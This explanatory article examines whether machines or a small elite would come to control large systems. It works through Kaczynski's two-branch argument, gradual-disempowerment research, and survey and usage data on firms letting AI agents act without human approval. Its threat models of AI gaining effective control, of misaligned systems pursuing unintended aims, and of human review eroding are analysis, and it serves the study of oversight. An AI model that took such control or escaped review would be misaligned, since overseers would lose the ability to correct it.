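# Who should control large machine systems: machines, a few people, or everyone?

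## What are the two options, and where does the argument come from?

Political thinkers and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have asked who would control the machinery a whole population relies on if machines came to do every kind of work better than people. Either the machines would make the decisions themselves, or people would keep control of them, in which case it matters a great deal which people. A short argument from 1995 holds that both options end badly. In the first, humanity comes to depend on machines it cannot overrule. In the second, a small elite rules everyone else and no longer needs them. The argument takes up a few paragraphs of a long essay by Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematician who killed three people with homemade bombs. It became well known after the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the computer scientist Bill Joy reprinted it.

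### Control, delegation and ownership

A large machine system is a network of machines and software that many people depend on, so a private car does not count. Examples include power grids, payment networks, cloud platforms (rented computing that other firms use to run their services) and fleets of AI agents (programs that carry out whole tasks for their users).

Control of a large machine system means the practical ability to set its aims, change its decisions and stop it. Nominal control is the legal or formal right to do these things without the knowledge, time or alternatives needed to use that right. For example, a minister has mostly nominal control of a country's payment network if the law allows the minister to shut it down but doing so would leave shops unable to sell food.

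Delegation is giving a machine the authority to decide, whether or not the giver can later take it back. A machine has autonomy to the extent that it makes and carries out decisions without a person approving each one. It can have autonomy without being conscious or having wishes; a thermostat, for example, has a little.

Owning a system is different from controlling it, as a power grid shows. Suppose a company owns the lines and pension funds hold its shares, so that millions of future pensioners indirectly own the grid. A separate grid operator owns no lines but decides from minute to minute which power stations run. Many real grids are split roughly this way. If the pension funds sold all their shares to one billionaire, the billionaire would get the profits, but the operator would still choose the same power stations. If the pension funds kept their shares and the operator replaced its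 control-room staff with software, a machine would choose the power stations, even though the dividends might not change.

So whoever owns a system may not be the one who decides what it does. An owner can often dismiss the managers, but that power is real only if the owner could get the grid run some other way. A country could divide the shares in its machines equally among its citizens and still have nobody able to overrule the machines.

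### The argument, premise by premise

FC (1995), in *Industrial Society and Its Future*, set out the argument in four numbered paragraphs, 171 to 174. (FC was Kaczynski's pseudonym.) Paragraph 171 supposes that industrial society survives the next several decades and comes to run smoothly. What follows is a supposition about machines and then a fork. Numbering the premises makes it easier to test them one at a time, and the numbers below are an addition to FC's text. Both branches share three:

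- A1: Computer scientists succeed in building machines that do all things better than people do.
- A2: Vast, organised systems of machines then do all the work, and no human effort is necessary.
- A3: Either people let the machines make all their own decisions without oversight, or people retain control over the machines.

The first branch can go by the name of the drift argument. FC rejects two familiar stories about machines taking over, the one in which humanity foolishly hands them power and the one in which they seize it. What FC expects is a slide into dependence, with no moment at which anyone chooses the outcome. Researchers now discuss a wider version of this idea as gradual disempowerment. The steps are these:

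- D1: Machine decisions bring better results than human ones, so people let machines make more and more of them.
- D2: The decisions needed to keep society running become so complex that people can no longer make them intelligently.
- D3: People depend on the machines so heavily that turning them off "would amount to suicide".
- D4: People who can neither take over the decisions nor do without the machines have no practical choice but to accept what the machines decide.
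- D5: Nobody can guess how such machines would behave, so the fate of humanity is at their mercy.

FC describes the machines as being in "effective control" at the end of this slide. In the terms defined above, D2 takes away the knowledge people would need to use their right to decide, and D3 takes away their alternatives. The right may remain unchanged in law, as nominal control.

The second branch, the elite argument, starts from the opposite case, in which people do keep control:

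- E1: Ordinary people control their own machines, such as a car or a personal computer, but a "tiny elite" controls the large systems.
- E2: Improved techniques give this elite greater control over everyone else than elites have now.
- E3: Because human work is no longer necessary, the elite no longer needs the mass of people.
- E4: The fate of everyone else then turns on the elite's character.
- E5: Even under kind rulers, people with nothing necessary to do lose their purpose and their freedom.

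E4 is implicit in the text. FC describes three sorts of elite. A ruthless elite might exterminate everyone else, a humane one might use propaganda or biological techniques to lower the birth rate until the rest died out, and a soft-hearted one would play the good shepherd. In the third case, everyone would have food, a hygienic upbringing and a hobby, and anyone who was unhappy would get "treatment". The list makes sense only if nothing outside the elite, such as a law, a vote or a rival, constrains it.

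E5 depends on a psychological theory from earlier in the essay. FC holds that people need what he calls the power process, which means having goals that take effort, attaining at least some of them and, for most people, pursuing them with some autonomy. If machines meet every need, people no longer have to make that effort. FC concludes that the rulers would have to re-engineer people to remove the need for the power process or divert it into harmless hobbies. He thinks people might then be happy, but would have the status of domestic animals. A reader who doubts the theory can reject E5 and still find E1 to E4 alarming.

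Only the elite argument predicts how people will fare. In the drift argument, D1 to D4, if true, establish a loss of control, and D5 adds only that we don't know what comes next. Someone could accept all five premises and still expect the machines to look after them well. Because the elite argument predicts an outcome, it needs more support. In particular, it moves from calling the masses "superfluous" to calling them a "useless burden". The second claim is about the resources people use rather than what they contribute, and it is far from obvious how much that use would matter to an elite whose machines produce everything.

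They also need different amounts of technology. Drift can begin long before A1 comes true, because delegating a decision requires only a machine that is better at that decision. E3 requires much more, because as long as some necessary work still takes people, those people can refuse to do it. FC saw part of this. In paragraph 175, FC forecasts that even if computer scientists fail to build artificial intelligence, machines will take over the simpler tasks, creating a growing surplus of workers at the lower levels of ability and rising demands on those who keep their jobs. That is a weaker form of E3, in which an elite can do without many people but not most.

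A harder problem is that support for one branch weakens the other. According to D2, the decisions become too complex for human beings, and the members of an elite are human beings. If D2 is true without exception, the elite's control over the machines also becomes nominal. For the second branch to be a stable future rather than a stage on the way to the first, somebody must remain able to understand and redirect the large systems. So evidence that people can supervise very capable machines weakens the drift argument and makes a lasting elite more believable, while evidence that they cannot has the opposite effects.

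The two options in A3, letting machines make *all* their decisions without oversight and retaining human control, are closer to the two ends of a scale, since societies can delegate some decisions and keep others. FC did not claim that the options were complete. Paragraph 176 mixes them, with machines doing the important work while people shine each other's shoes and wait on each other's tables, and in paragraph 177 FC concedes that the scenarios do not exhaust the possibilities. FC adds that it can envision no plausible scenario that is any more palatable, but this only tells us what one author could imagine, so it should count for little as a premise.

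### How the passage reached its readers

Kaczynski's bombing campaign began in 1978 and lasted 17 years. The FBI's *The Unabomber* (2008) counts three people killed and 24 injured. In June 1995 he sent the roughly 35,000-word essay to The New York Times and The Washington Post and threatened to post another bomb "with intent to kill" unless one of them printed it. Attorney General Janet Reno and FBI director Louis Freeh recommended publication, hoping that a reader would recognise the author. The Post printed the essay on 19 September 1995, and Kaczynski's brother David recognised it. Investigators arrested Kaczynski in April 1996, and he pleaded guilty in January 1998.

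The passage would probably have been known only as part of that story if Kurzweil had not quoted it at length in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), a largely hopeful book about people merging with computers. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) describes how Joy, then chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, ran into Kurzweil in a hotel bar at a conference in the autumn of 1998 and came away with a partial preprint of the book. Joy was most troubled by a page headed "The New Luddite Challenge". The book named the passage's author only on the next page, and Joy began handing it to friends and watching their reactions as they turned the page.

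Joy had personal reasons to stop reading the book. One of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured his friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist, and Joy thought he might easily be the next target. In the April 2000 issue of Wired magazine, Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and, in his view, criminally insane, but wrote that he "saw some merit in the reasoning in this single passage". He read it mainly as a case of unintended consequences in complex systems, like the antibiotic overuse that bred resistant bacteria, and he found similar material in the forecasts of the roboticist Hans Moravec.

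Joy flew to Los Angeles to get a reaction to the passages from Danny Hillis, a builder of supercomputers. Responding to Kurzweil's scenario of humans merging with robots, Hillis said that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. He seems to have meant this as reassurance. But FC's drift argument describes this same process, so Hillis disagreed only about whether it is bad.

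Joy's main fear was of engineered organisms, tiny machines and robots that could multiply beyond anyone's power to stop them, and the passage was never the centre of his article. Within weeks, The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) pointed out that sensationalists, or perhaps Sun's business rivals, had seized on the Kaczynski quotation anyway. The excerpt in both Kurzweil and Joy runs from paragraph 172 to 174, so their readers saw the two options without FC's admission, three paragraphs later, that there might be others.

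This history does not make the premises true or false. FC wrote them to argue for destroying industrial society, but they do not entail that conclusion, and a person can assess D3 or E1 without taking a view on it. The essay's purpose does give readers one fair reason for suspicion, because an author who wants every technological future to look intolerable has little incentive to search for tolerable ones.

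### Older versions of the same worry

Most of the ideas in the argument are much older than 1995. Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, published *Darwin Among the Machines* as a letter in a Christchurch newspaper on 13 June 1863, under the name "Cellarius". He proposed, half in jest, that machines were evolving, that people were breeding their own successors, and that man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". FC's elite argument ends with the same image, but with human masters instead of mechanical ones. Butler thought the arrangement might be rather comfortable, because the machines would treat people kindly if they needed people to feed them, repair them and build new ones.

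A2 removes that mutual need. If machines also do the mining, repairs and manufacture, Butler's reason for expecting kindness no longer holds, and FC gives no other. Butler ends his letter by calling for every machine to be destroyed. If people answer that this is impossible, he says, their servitude has already begun. D3 is the same test with the argument about suicide added. Butler returned to the theme in *Erewhon*, a novel published in March 1872, where he invented a country whose people had taken his advice and got rid of their machines.

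Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, worried about both branches. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), he judged that governing machines were less dangerous in themselves than as tools some people could use to increase their control over the rest, which is close to E2. In his 1960 article on the moral and technical consequences of automation, he argued that a machine may act so fast that the damage is done before people have understood what it is doing and objected. FC's D2 covers only complexity. Speed is a separate reason why a supervisor might fail, and it applies even to decisions that people could fully understand given more time.

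By the 1970s the subject had a scholarly literature. *Autonomous Technology*, by the political theorist Winner (1977), appeared 18 years before FC's essay and has a section on "technological drift" and a chapter on complexity and the loss of agency. Winner was impatient with studies that trace a technology's effects and then announce that it is up to mankind to choose between good and evil. "Poor mankind," he wrote, was still "left holding the bag". His complaint also applies to A3, because "human control" doesn't specify who would have control, and mankind has no institution through which it could decide.

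Winner traced his interest in the subject to a speech he heard at Berkeley in December 1964. The speaker urged students to throw their bodies on the gears of the machine until it stopped, and to show "the people who run it" and "the people who own it" that it would not work unless the students were free. Like the power-grid example, the speech distinguishes those who run the machine from those who own it. The speaker's threat also assumed that the machine could not run without the students, whereas the kind of machine A2 describes would run without anyone.

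## How could machines gain control without anyone deciding to hand it over?

The need for human work gave the Berkeley students their leverage, and the strongest modern version of the drift argument is about what happens once that need has gone. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people fairly well because none of them could run without people. The International Conference on Machine Learning later published a version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), as a position paper, a format for arguing a case. It reports no experiment, so its conclusion depends entirely on its premises.

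FC's D5 left the outcome open, but Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to expect a bad one even if no machine seeks power. Each AI system could do just what its user asked while the economy as a whole moved away from what people want.

### Why institutions serve people at all

People influence institutions deliberately by voting, striking, boycotting companies and giving money to causes. They also influence them without meaning to, because institutions need human workers and so have to keep them alive, trained and more or less willing. Kulveit and colleagues think this unintended influence probably matters more than the deliberate kind, and that people overlook it because every society has had it.

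A customer who buys a cup of coffee sets farmers, shippers and baristas to work, though she will never meet most of them and they have no particular wish to please her. She can do this because she has money, mainly from her own work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of national output, and pay for work has accounted for around 60% of it for more than a century. Most of the economy therefore consists of people making things for other people. If machines did the work, the customer would lose the wages she uses to buy coffee, even though she would still have the legal right to buy it.

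Governments depend on people for taxes and soldiers, and culture has always depended on them to spread ideas. An ideology that ruined its followers therefore tended to die out with them. That limit weakens once machines can write, pass on and select ideas. A fairly harmless early case is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in training data, and models from other companies could later take on the same character after a few lines of prompting.

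A healthy institution may not be able to correct an unhealthy one. Suppose wages collapse and the state supports everybody from a tax on AI companies. People can still eat, but they now depend on a state that no longer depends on them, so the problem has moved from the economy to the government. An unhealthy institution can also influence the ones that should correct it, as when the tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape law and public attitudes.

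Slave plantations are a difficulty for this part of the argument, because they needed human labour as badly as any economy ever has and still treated the labourers atrociously. Being needed gives workers leverage only if they can withhold their work. Kulveit and colleagues accept that societies dependent on people have seized property and committed genocide. They claim only that dependence limited how bad things could get, because a system that cannot keep its people alive eventually collapses. That is much weaker protection than a guarantee of decent treatment. Workers who are free to organise have more to lose from the end of work, but they usually also have votes and courts, which would not disappear as soon as the jobs did.

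### Four pressures to replace people

Kulveit and colleagues name four incentives that push an economy from human to machine labour.

Competition affects control most directly. A firm whose managers approve every decision will react more slowly than a rival that lets software pick its suppliers and investments, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the careful firm to fall behind, perhaps until it cannot compete at all. Nobody has to plan this. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), an earlier paper by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, overseers check everything carefully at first, but after they find nothing to correct for months or years, their employers drop the checks to save money. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes a stage before that, in which people compete against teams of people and AI assistants, not machines alone. If those teams win because they are faster,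 but their work reflects human values less well, people have begun to lose control even though everyone on the winning team still has a job. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) similarly argues that deploying AI without verifying its work becomes "privately rational", meaning that it benefits the individual firm even if it leaves everyone with less control.

Software can also be copied easily, which attracts investors but makes supervision harder. Training another tax specialist takes years, but once a program can do the job, a thousand more copies cost only the computing time, and they work through the night. If one reviewer can check 100 decisions a day, and the firm's software goes from making 100 a day to 10,000, the firm must find 99 more reviewers or let 99% of the decisions through unchecked.

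Employment rules and taxes add to the imbalance. An employer who hires a person must meet minimum wage and safety standards and pay social security contributions, while AI systems carry few equivalent costs. If a worker and a program would each cost $50,000 a year before a 10% employer's contribution for the worker, the program saves the firm $5,000 even if it is no better at the job. The European Union and China already had binding AI rules in January 2025, so Kulveit and colleagues overstated the gap when they wrote then that AI operated in a "regulatory vacuum". However, those rules mostly leave the price advantage in place. This is probably the easiest of the four pressures to remove, because a legislature can change a tax.

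Finally, people stop learning skills that they expect machines to take over. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. An accounting firm that expects software to do its junior work within five years may stop hiring trainees now. Ten years later it has few senior accountants who can check the software, even if the software turned out worse than expected.

Copying, unequal rules and lost training mostly lead to machines replacing workers, which is different from people handing over decisions. A firm could employ nobody below its board, and the board could still read every important proposal. Holding everything else constant makes it easier to see how competition affects the board's review.

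### Two firms and a rule

Suppose two firms each produce 100 units a year. People at the careful firm review every decision, and its output grows 3% a year. The fast firm lets machines decide, and its output grows 5% a year. With these invented numbers, the careful firm's share of joint output after *t* years is 1.03^t ÷ (1.03^t + 1.05^t).

| Year | Careful firm's output | Fast firm's output | Careful firm's share |
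|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 10 | 134 | 163 | 45% |
| 30 | 243 | 432 | 36% |
| 60 | 589 | 1,868 | 24% |

After 30 years, the careful firm has more than doubled in size, and nobody there has made a mistake or handed over control. But the share of the two firms' combined output that people review has fallen from half to about 36%.

That decline is slow. With a gap of two percentage points, the careful firm would take more than a century to fall below 10%. If the fast firm grew at 13%, the careful firm would be down to about 6% in 30 years. But if the careful firm's directors see in year 10 that their share has fallen to 45% and decide to copy their rival, the reviewed share drops to zero at once. Firms often copy each other, so switching is a more plausible route to drift than slow shrinkage.

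The example also assumes that review slows growth and has no benefit, but reviewers sometimes prevent disasters. If a single failure destroyed 44% of the fast firm's output at any point in the 30 years, the two firms would be level at the end. Better review tools would also help. If they reduced the growth lost to review from two percentage points to half a point, the careful firm would still have a 46% share after 30 years.

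Now suppose a law requires both firms to review every decision. Both grow at 3%, each keeps half of the output, and people review all of it. Joint output in year 30 is 485 units instead of 675, about 28% less. Each firm also has a reason to cheat, because one that secretly stopped reviewing could end up 78% larger than one that complied. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the more value a limit sacrifices, the harder companies will work to get around it, so they regard such limits mostly as stopgaps.

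This is even harder when the two firms are in different countries. If only one country passes the law, the table applies again, with countries in place of firms. The largest economies might then be the ones where people had given up the most influence.

Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate how strong the competition would be, and the question remains open. The researcher Tom Davidson takes it up in his 2025 notes, *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, pointing out that only a few states and AI companies lead the field, that governments can regulate companies, and that rivals who meet repeatedly can often sustain cooperation. One government can easily impose a binding rule on two firms, but two great powers have no authority above them, so a binding rule between them would be hard to establish, even with only two parties to persuade.

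### Losing influence and losing the means to live

People's share of economic influence can shrink even while they keep or increase their wealth, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. The careful firm in the example is in this position. Household incomes might keep rising through dividends or state payments while a growing part of the economy served purposes that no person had chosen, such as building computing centres to run calculations nobody understands.

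In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that is rich by the usual measures. This could happen if machines outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. If people's incomes double while the price of energy triples, they can afford a third less energy. Once people account for only a small part of demand, markets might also stop supplying resource-intensive goods that only people buy, though entertainment could stay almost free.

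Relative loss leads to absolute loss only if the prices of necessities rise faster than human incomes and nobody intervenes. Kulveit and colleagues describe how this could happen but don't estimate how likely it is.

Some people doubt that a relative loss of power is bad. In a comment on Kulveit's forum post *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Matthew Barnett suggested that a gradual and peaceful loss of human power could be good from an impartial point of view. The aristocracy lost influence through the industrial revolution, and few people regret it. Kulveit and colleagues use the same history as a warning, because English landowners began with most of the capital and still lost their position to entrepreneurs. Both readings can be right, since the landowners' grandchildren were still protected by laws that other humans made. The dispute is about whether anything similar would protect people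 in an economy run by machines.

Davidson raises a different question, about who exactly would lose power. When wages disappear, income goes to the people who own capital. If their AI systems do what they want, the systems can invest for them as well as for anyone else. The drift would then leave power with a few people, and Davidson finds it hard to see how they would lose it unless the AI systems were misaligned, meaning that they pursued aims their developers did not intend. He guesses that a future in which everybody loses power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI, though he labels his notes "very rough".

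A defender of the drift argument could reply that these owners might not control what they own. Britain collects taxes in the King's name, but the King has almost no say in how the government spends them. A billionaire whose software chose all his investments, wrote his briefings and picked his advisers might be in a similar position. The comparison shows that someone can keep a title after losing the power that came with it, but it doesn't show that this happens quietly, since English kings lost their power through a civil war, an execution and a revolution. Where Davidson is right, the drift argument becomes the elite argument, at least while the elite stays in charge.

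### The missing opposition

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that gradual scenarios leave out wars and revolutions. The paper mainly criticises a scenario by Kulveit and colleagues and a related one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which many smaller harms add up to a collapse. Jedlička says that in both, each loss makes the next one easier and nothing pushes back, whereas large technological changes in the past provoked organised resistance. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rural rioters smashed threshing machines in the early 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters have used a strike to demand rules on AI.

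Jedlička also doubts that the drift would be uniform. The European Union protects workers more than the United States does, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls China's economy, so AI should spread at different speeds and meet different obstacles in each place. This counts against Kulveit and colleagues' claim that disempowerment would be "global and permanent".

Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and coordinate to resist. They reply that companies would spend their growing wealth on influencing law and opinion, while governments could use AI to predict and stop unrest. They describe how the resistance might lose, but they don't show that it would.

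Their best reply is that resistance depends on leverage, which people could lose. The screenwriters could strike because studios needed scripts, but future strikers would have less leverage if their employers could do without them entirely. Jedlička also concedes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. Countries that held back would face the same problem as careful firms, which risk losing ground to less careful competitors. And in relative disempowerment, people get richer even as they lose influence, so things may never get bad enough to start a revolt.

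This reply supports the drift argument but also adds a deadline to it. Opposition can work while employers and governments still need people, so the argument succeeds only if people fail to use that time. Davidson is optimistic here because a slow danger gives people a chance to study it and respond as it emerges. Jedlička, who is less optimistic, allows that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before a sudden revolt, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order. A revolt that comes after employers and governments stop needing people may not achieve much.

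### Dependence and permanent loss

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that an unopposed drift toward machine control would not be reversible. Hendrycks wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. Most of the document is about rivalry between states, but a short passage on the "erosion of control" describes a slide in three stages.

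In the first stage, dependence on AI leads to more dependence. AI systems start with emails and office tasks, then run departments and supply chains at a pace people can match only by using more AI. In the second stage, entanglement, nobody can separate essential services from AI without risking a collapse, and people have lost the skills they would need to take over. In the last stage, people cede authority. A government that removed AI from its armed forces would leave them outmatched, so it keeps the systems whether or not it trusts them. These "small, apparently sensible decisions" leave the machines in "effective control", a phrase FC also used.

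Hendrycks and colleagues compare entangled AI to a power grid, which no country can shut off without immense harm. The comparison partly undercuts their argument, because people have depended on grids for a century, yet engineers still decide which power stations run and governments still decide what kind to build. A society that cannot stop a system may still be able to set its aims and change its decisions. People lose control through entanglement only if they can no longer redirect the system either, which depends more on the skills they have lost than on how much harm shutting it down would do.

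In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (8 October 2026), Sienicki and Sienicki break each route to catastrophe into steps and require separate evidence for each one. In gradual disempowerment, important authority is transferred to AI, people's real influence declines, they lose any realistic means of restoring it, and the loss becomes permanent. Evidence that people depend on AI supports at most the first two steps. Failure to recover by a certain date does not establish permanence, since people might recover later.

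They use two quantities to keep the questions apart. *H* is how much real influence people have at a given time, from 0 for none to 1 for strong. *Q* is the probability that, once some hazardous process is under way, people avoid permanently losing their influence, either by keeping it or by regaining it. Neither has an agreed measurement, but the distinction is useful. A town whose water system runs entirely on software it cannot override has a low *H* for water. A neighboring town that still trains engineers who could take over its system within a month has a high *Q*. For the drift argument, the more worrying case is one where *H* looks high while *Q* falls. This could happen if managers still make the decisions but their firms quietly stop training successors.

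Sienicki and Sienicki partly accept the objection that dependence by itself destroys the means of recovery. They argue that an organisation's control can become nominal even while it keeps physical access to the system, but that it can avoid this by keeping independent fallbacks and skilled staff, and by rehearsing the change-over.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) takes the reply further by describing a "capacity cascade," in which governments keep moving money and experts from long-term work to the latest visible crisis. Analysts who could foresee slow dangers leave, and after some decades the institution can no longer even frame the problem. Once human capacity falls below a certain threshold, rebuilding it would take years of spending, which always loses out to quicker returns from AI. In Sahoo's simulation, institutions cross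 the threshold within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 if governments adopt the usual safeguards. These figures come from a model's equations, not records of real institutions, so they illustrate the mechanism but can't be used to predict its timing.

Sahoo's cascade makes recovery expensive but not impossible. Governments at war have paid for things that no peacetime budget would allow, and a society that understood its position might do the same. It could retrain people and take back one service after another over twenty years, rather than switch everything off in one night as D3 seems to imagine. But the first firm or country to do so would be in the position of the careful firm in the table, paying for review while its rivals did not. A slow reversal therefore needs the same binding agreement that could have prevented the drift, and people would have to reach it with fewer skills and less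 leverage than they have now. Whether they could is uncertain, so dependence does not prove that control is permanently lost.

### Which premises are empirical

Evidence could settle much of this argument, though not all of it.

| Premise | Kind of claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions serve people largely because they need human work | Empirical, about history | States that treat people well while needing little from them |
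| Firms that drop human review outgrow firms that keep it | Empirical, testable now | Careful firms growing as fast, or avoiding costly failures |
| Expected automation reduces training | Empirical, testable now | Steady hiring of trainees in jobs that AI is likely to take over |
| Opposition will fail or come too late | Forecast | Lasting limits won while workers still have leverage |
| People will lose every realistic means of restoring control | Forecast | Working fallbacks and successful rehearsals |
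| A smaller share of influence is a serious loss even for people who grow richer | Value judgement | No measurement could settle it |

Informed people disagree most sharply over the claim about review. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicts that AI's economic effects will take decades, that control will stay mainly with people and organisations, and that controlling AI will become a growing part of human work. If so, the economy would still need human labour, and people would keep, in a new form, the unintended hold over it that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The essay's forecast is about adoption, so rapid gains in AI's abilities don't refute it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* also treats checking as the scarce step, but argues that the supply of human checkers barely grows as the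 machines' output does, so firms let more of that output through unverified. Both accounts make human verification valuable, but they differ on whether firms will pay for enough of it.

Gradual loss of control is also hard to measure. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, how much money those systems spend unsupervised, and the complexity of new laws as a rough guide to whether people can still follow them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that the concept still lacks a clear formal definition, even for military systems alone, and that small losses of control may escape notice until people have already given up their authority. That may be true, but it would also let someone who already believes control is slipping treat a decade without visible losses as confirmation.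 The premises about review and training are more useful because someone can check in five years whether the firms that cut human review grew faster and whether accounting firms still hire trainees.

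## How much decision-making have organisations already delegated?

The drift argument begins with people letting machines make more and more decisions. By the end of 2026, researchers could test that step directly with surveys of managers and records of how people use AI agents. The surveys cover many industries, but their headline figures range from 10% to 70%. The usage records are more precise, though most come from AI companies and concern programming.

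### What managers report

Four recent surveys asked senior staff what they let AI do without a person's approval. The accounting and consulting firm EY (2026) ran one with the research company Oxford Economics in July and August. Help Net Security covered two others, one by the market research firm Vanson Bourne (*87% say their AI controls need to work better*) and one of IT and security staff (*AI agent permissions are outrunning security*). The Russian trade site Sostav reported on the fourth, by the Indian IT company Tata Consultancy Services.

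| Survey | Who answered | What counted as a yes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| EY | 1,754 business and government leaders at large organisations that already use agents | Agents make or approve material business decisions | 41% |
| EY | The same leaders | Agents start financial transactions | 21% |
| EY | The same leaders | Agents sign and execute contracts | 19% |
| Vanson Bourne | 3,600 decision-makers at companies with revenue above $500 million | AI acts within defined rules without routine review, or finishes whole processes with no human approval | 54% to 59%, by type of AI |
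| IT and security survey | 1,100 decision-makers | AI makes decisions and takes actions that would have needed human approval a year ago | 70% |
| Tata Consultancy Services | More than 1,300 leaders in 25 countries | Agents decide across several business functions without human sign-off | 10% |

Much of the spread comes from the wording. Suppose a retailer lets an agent refund customers up to $50 without review, while managers approve everything else. If a clerk had to approve those refunds last year, the retailer belongs in the 70%. It also counts for Vanson Bourne, because the agent works within a defined rule. It doesn't count for Tata, because refunds are a single function. It counts for EY only if its managers consider refunds "material".

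Vanson Bourne's question is especially broad because it covers both software that follows a rule without review and software that runs a whole process alone. Robotic process automation, which repeats fixed steps such as copying invoice details from one program to another, scored 56%, the same as machine learning. Companies were letting such software run unreviewed long before anyone sold AI agents.

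On attitudes, Help Net Security's *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* reports that 77% of respondents say their organisation hesitates to let AI make an operational decision without a person's approval. This is compatible with the 70% figure. The retailer, for example, could give both answers because it lets AI handle refunds but hesitates over everything else.

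Managers may also not know what their agents do. In the IT and security survey, 84% said they could see how AI reaches their data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

The companies behind these numbers, or quoted alongside them, sell related services. EY advises clients on AI, and Tata builds and runs IT systems for its clients. The article on the Vanson Bourne survey quotes the chief executive of Avanade, an IT consultancy, and the article on IT and security staff quotes an executive at Illumio, whose software limits which systems can connect to each other. Companies that sell controls benefit when managers worry about control, so the alarming figures are worth reading closely. For example, EY's headline figure that 99% of organisations had an agent problem or near miss in the past year includes wrong actions that somebody blocked before they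 had any effect, and the survey did not measure severity.

None of the surveys measures what share of decisions machines make. EY's 41% is a share of organisations, so an organisation that has delegated one material decision counts as much as one that has delegated thousands. The surveys also leave out most small firms, and EY left out organisations that use no agents. They indicate that many large organisations let AI make some decisions alone, while few have given it authority across the business.

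### Approving less and interrupting more

Usage records measure delegation without relying on what managers believe about it. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, writes, runs and edits software on a user's instructions. By default, it asks for approval before it changes a file or runs a command, but users can turn on full auto-approval, which lets it continue without asking.

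Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared new and experienced users. People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They stopped it in about 9% of turns, against 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is the stretch of work between an instruction and the agent's next stop.)

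Auto-approval and interruptions can rise together because interrupting replaces approving as a way to supervise. Someone who approves every command can refuse a bad one before it runs, so she seldom needs to interrupt. Once she turns on auto-approval, interrupting is the main way left to stop a mistake in progress. She has delegated the individual decisions but still watches the work as a whole.

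It is harder to tell how closely users watch the agent. A later Anthropic study found that each instruction sets off around ten actions on average, so interrupting 9% of turns means stepping in about once every 110 actions. Not every interruption corrects an error. Users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, while in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic did not measure whether people interrupt at the right moments.

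The comparison may also exaggerate how much any one person changes. It covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study appeared in February 2026 had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been readier to delegate from the start. The pattern also didn't hold among Anthropic's own staff, whose average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

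The same study sampled nearly a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. People appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Approving each step becomes less practical as the steps multiply, so people were least involved in the work that was hardest to follow. The overall figure was 73%, which is an upper limit because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement when there was none.

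### Choosing the goal and choosing the method

An agent that picks a file name has less authority than one that decides what to build. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) separated these two kinds of decision in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and judged who had made them. People made about 70% of planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished, but 20% of execution decisions, such as which code to write.

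This is a better measure of delegation than a count of approvals, because a person can approve a hundred commands without having chosen any of them. It suggests that people mostly keep control over a system's aims. Skilled people don't seem to keep more of the work for themselves. Experts' instructions set off about 12 actions each, compared with five for novices, and experts' sessions succeeded more often.

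The division may be less neat than the percentages suggest, because they count every decision equally. A choice of method can matter more than the stated goal, as when a program asked to cut delivery costs decides which suppliers to drop. The study also left out sessions that run without a user taking part, in which people have delegated the most. Anthropic describes these sessions as a substantial share of activity.

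Organisations can delegate even the approval step to a machine. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced a setting in which a second program checks each action for signs of danger before it runs, so users no longer have to choose between approving every action themselves and running without checks. An organisation using this setting could truthfully say that every action is reviewed, even if no person reviews any of them.

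### Research at the AI companies

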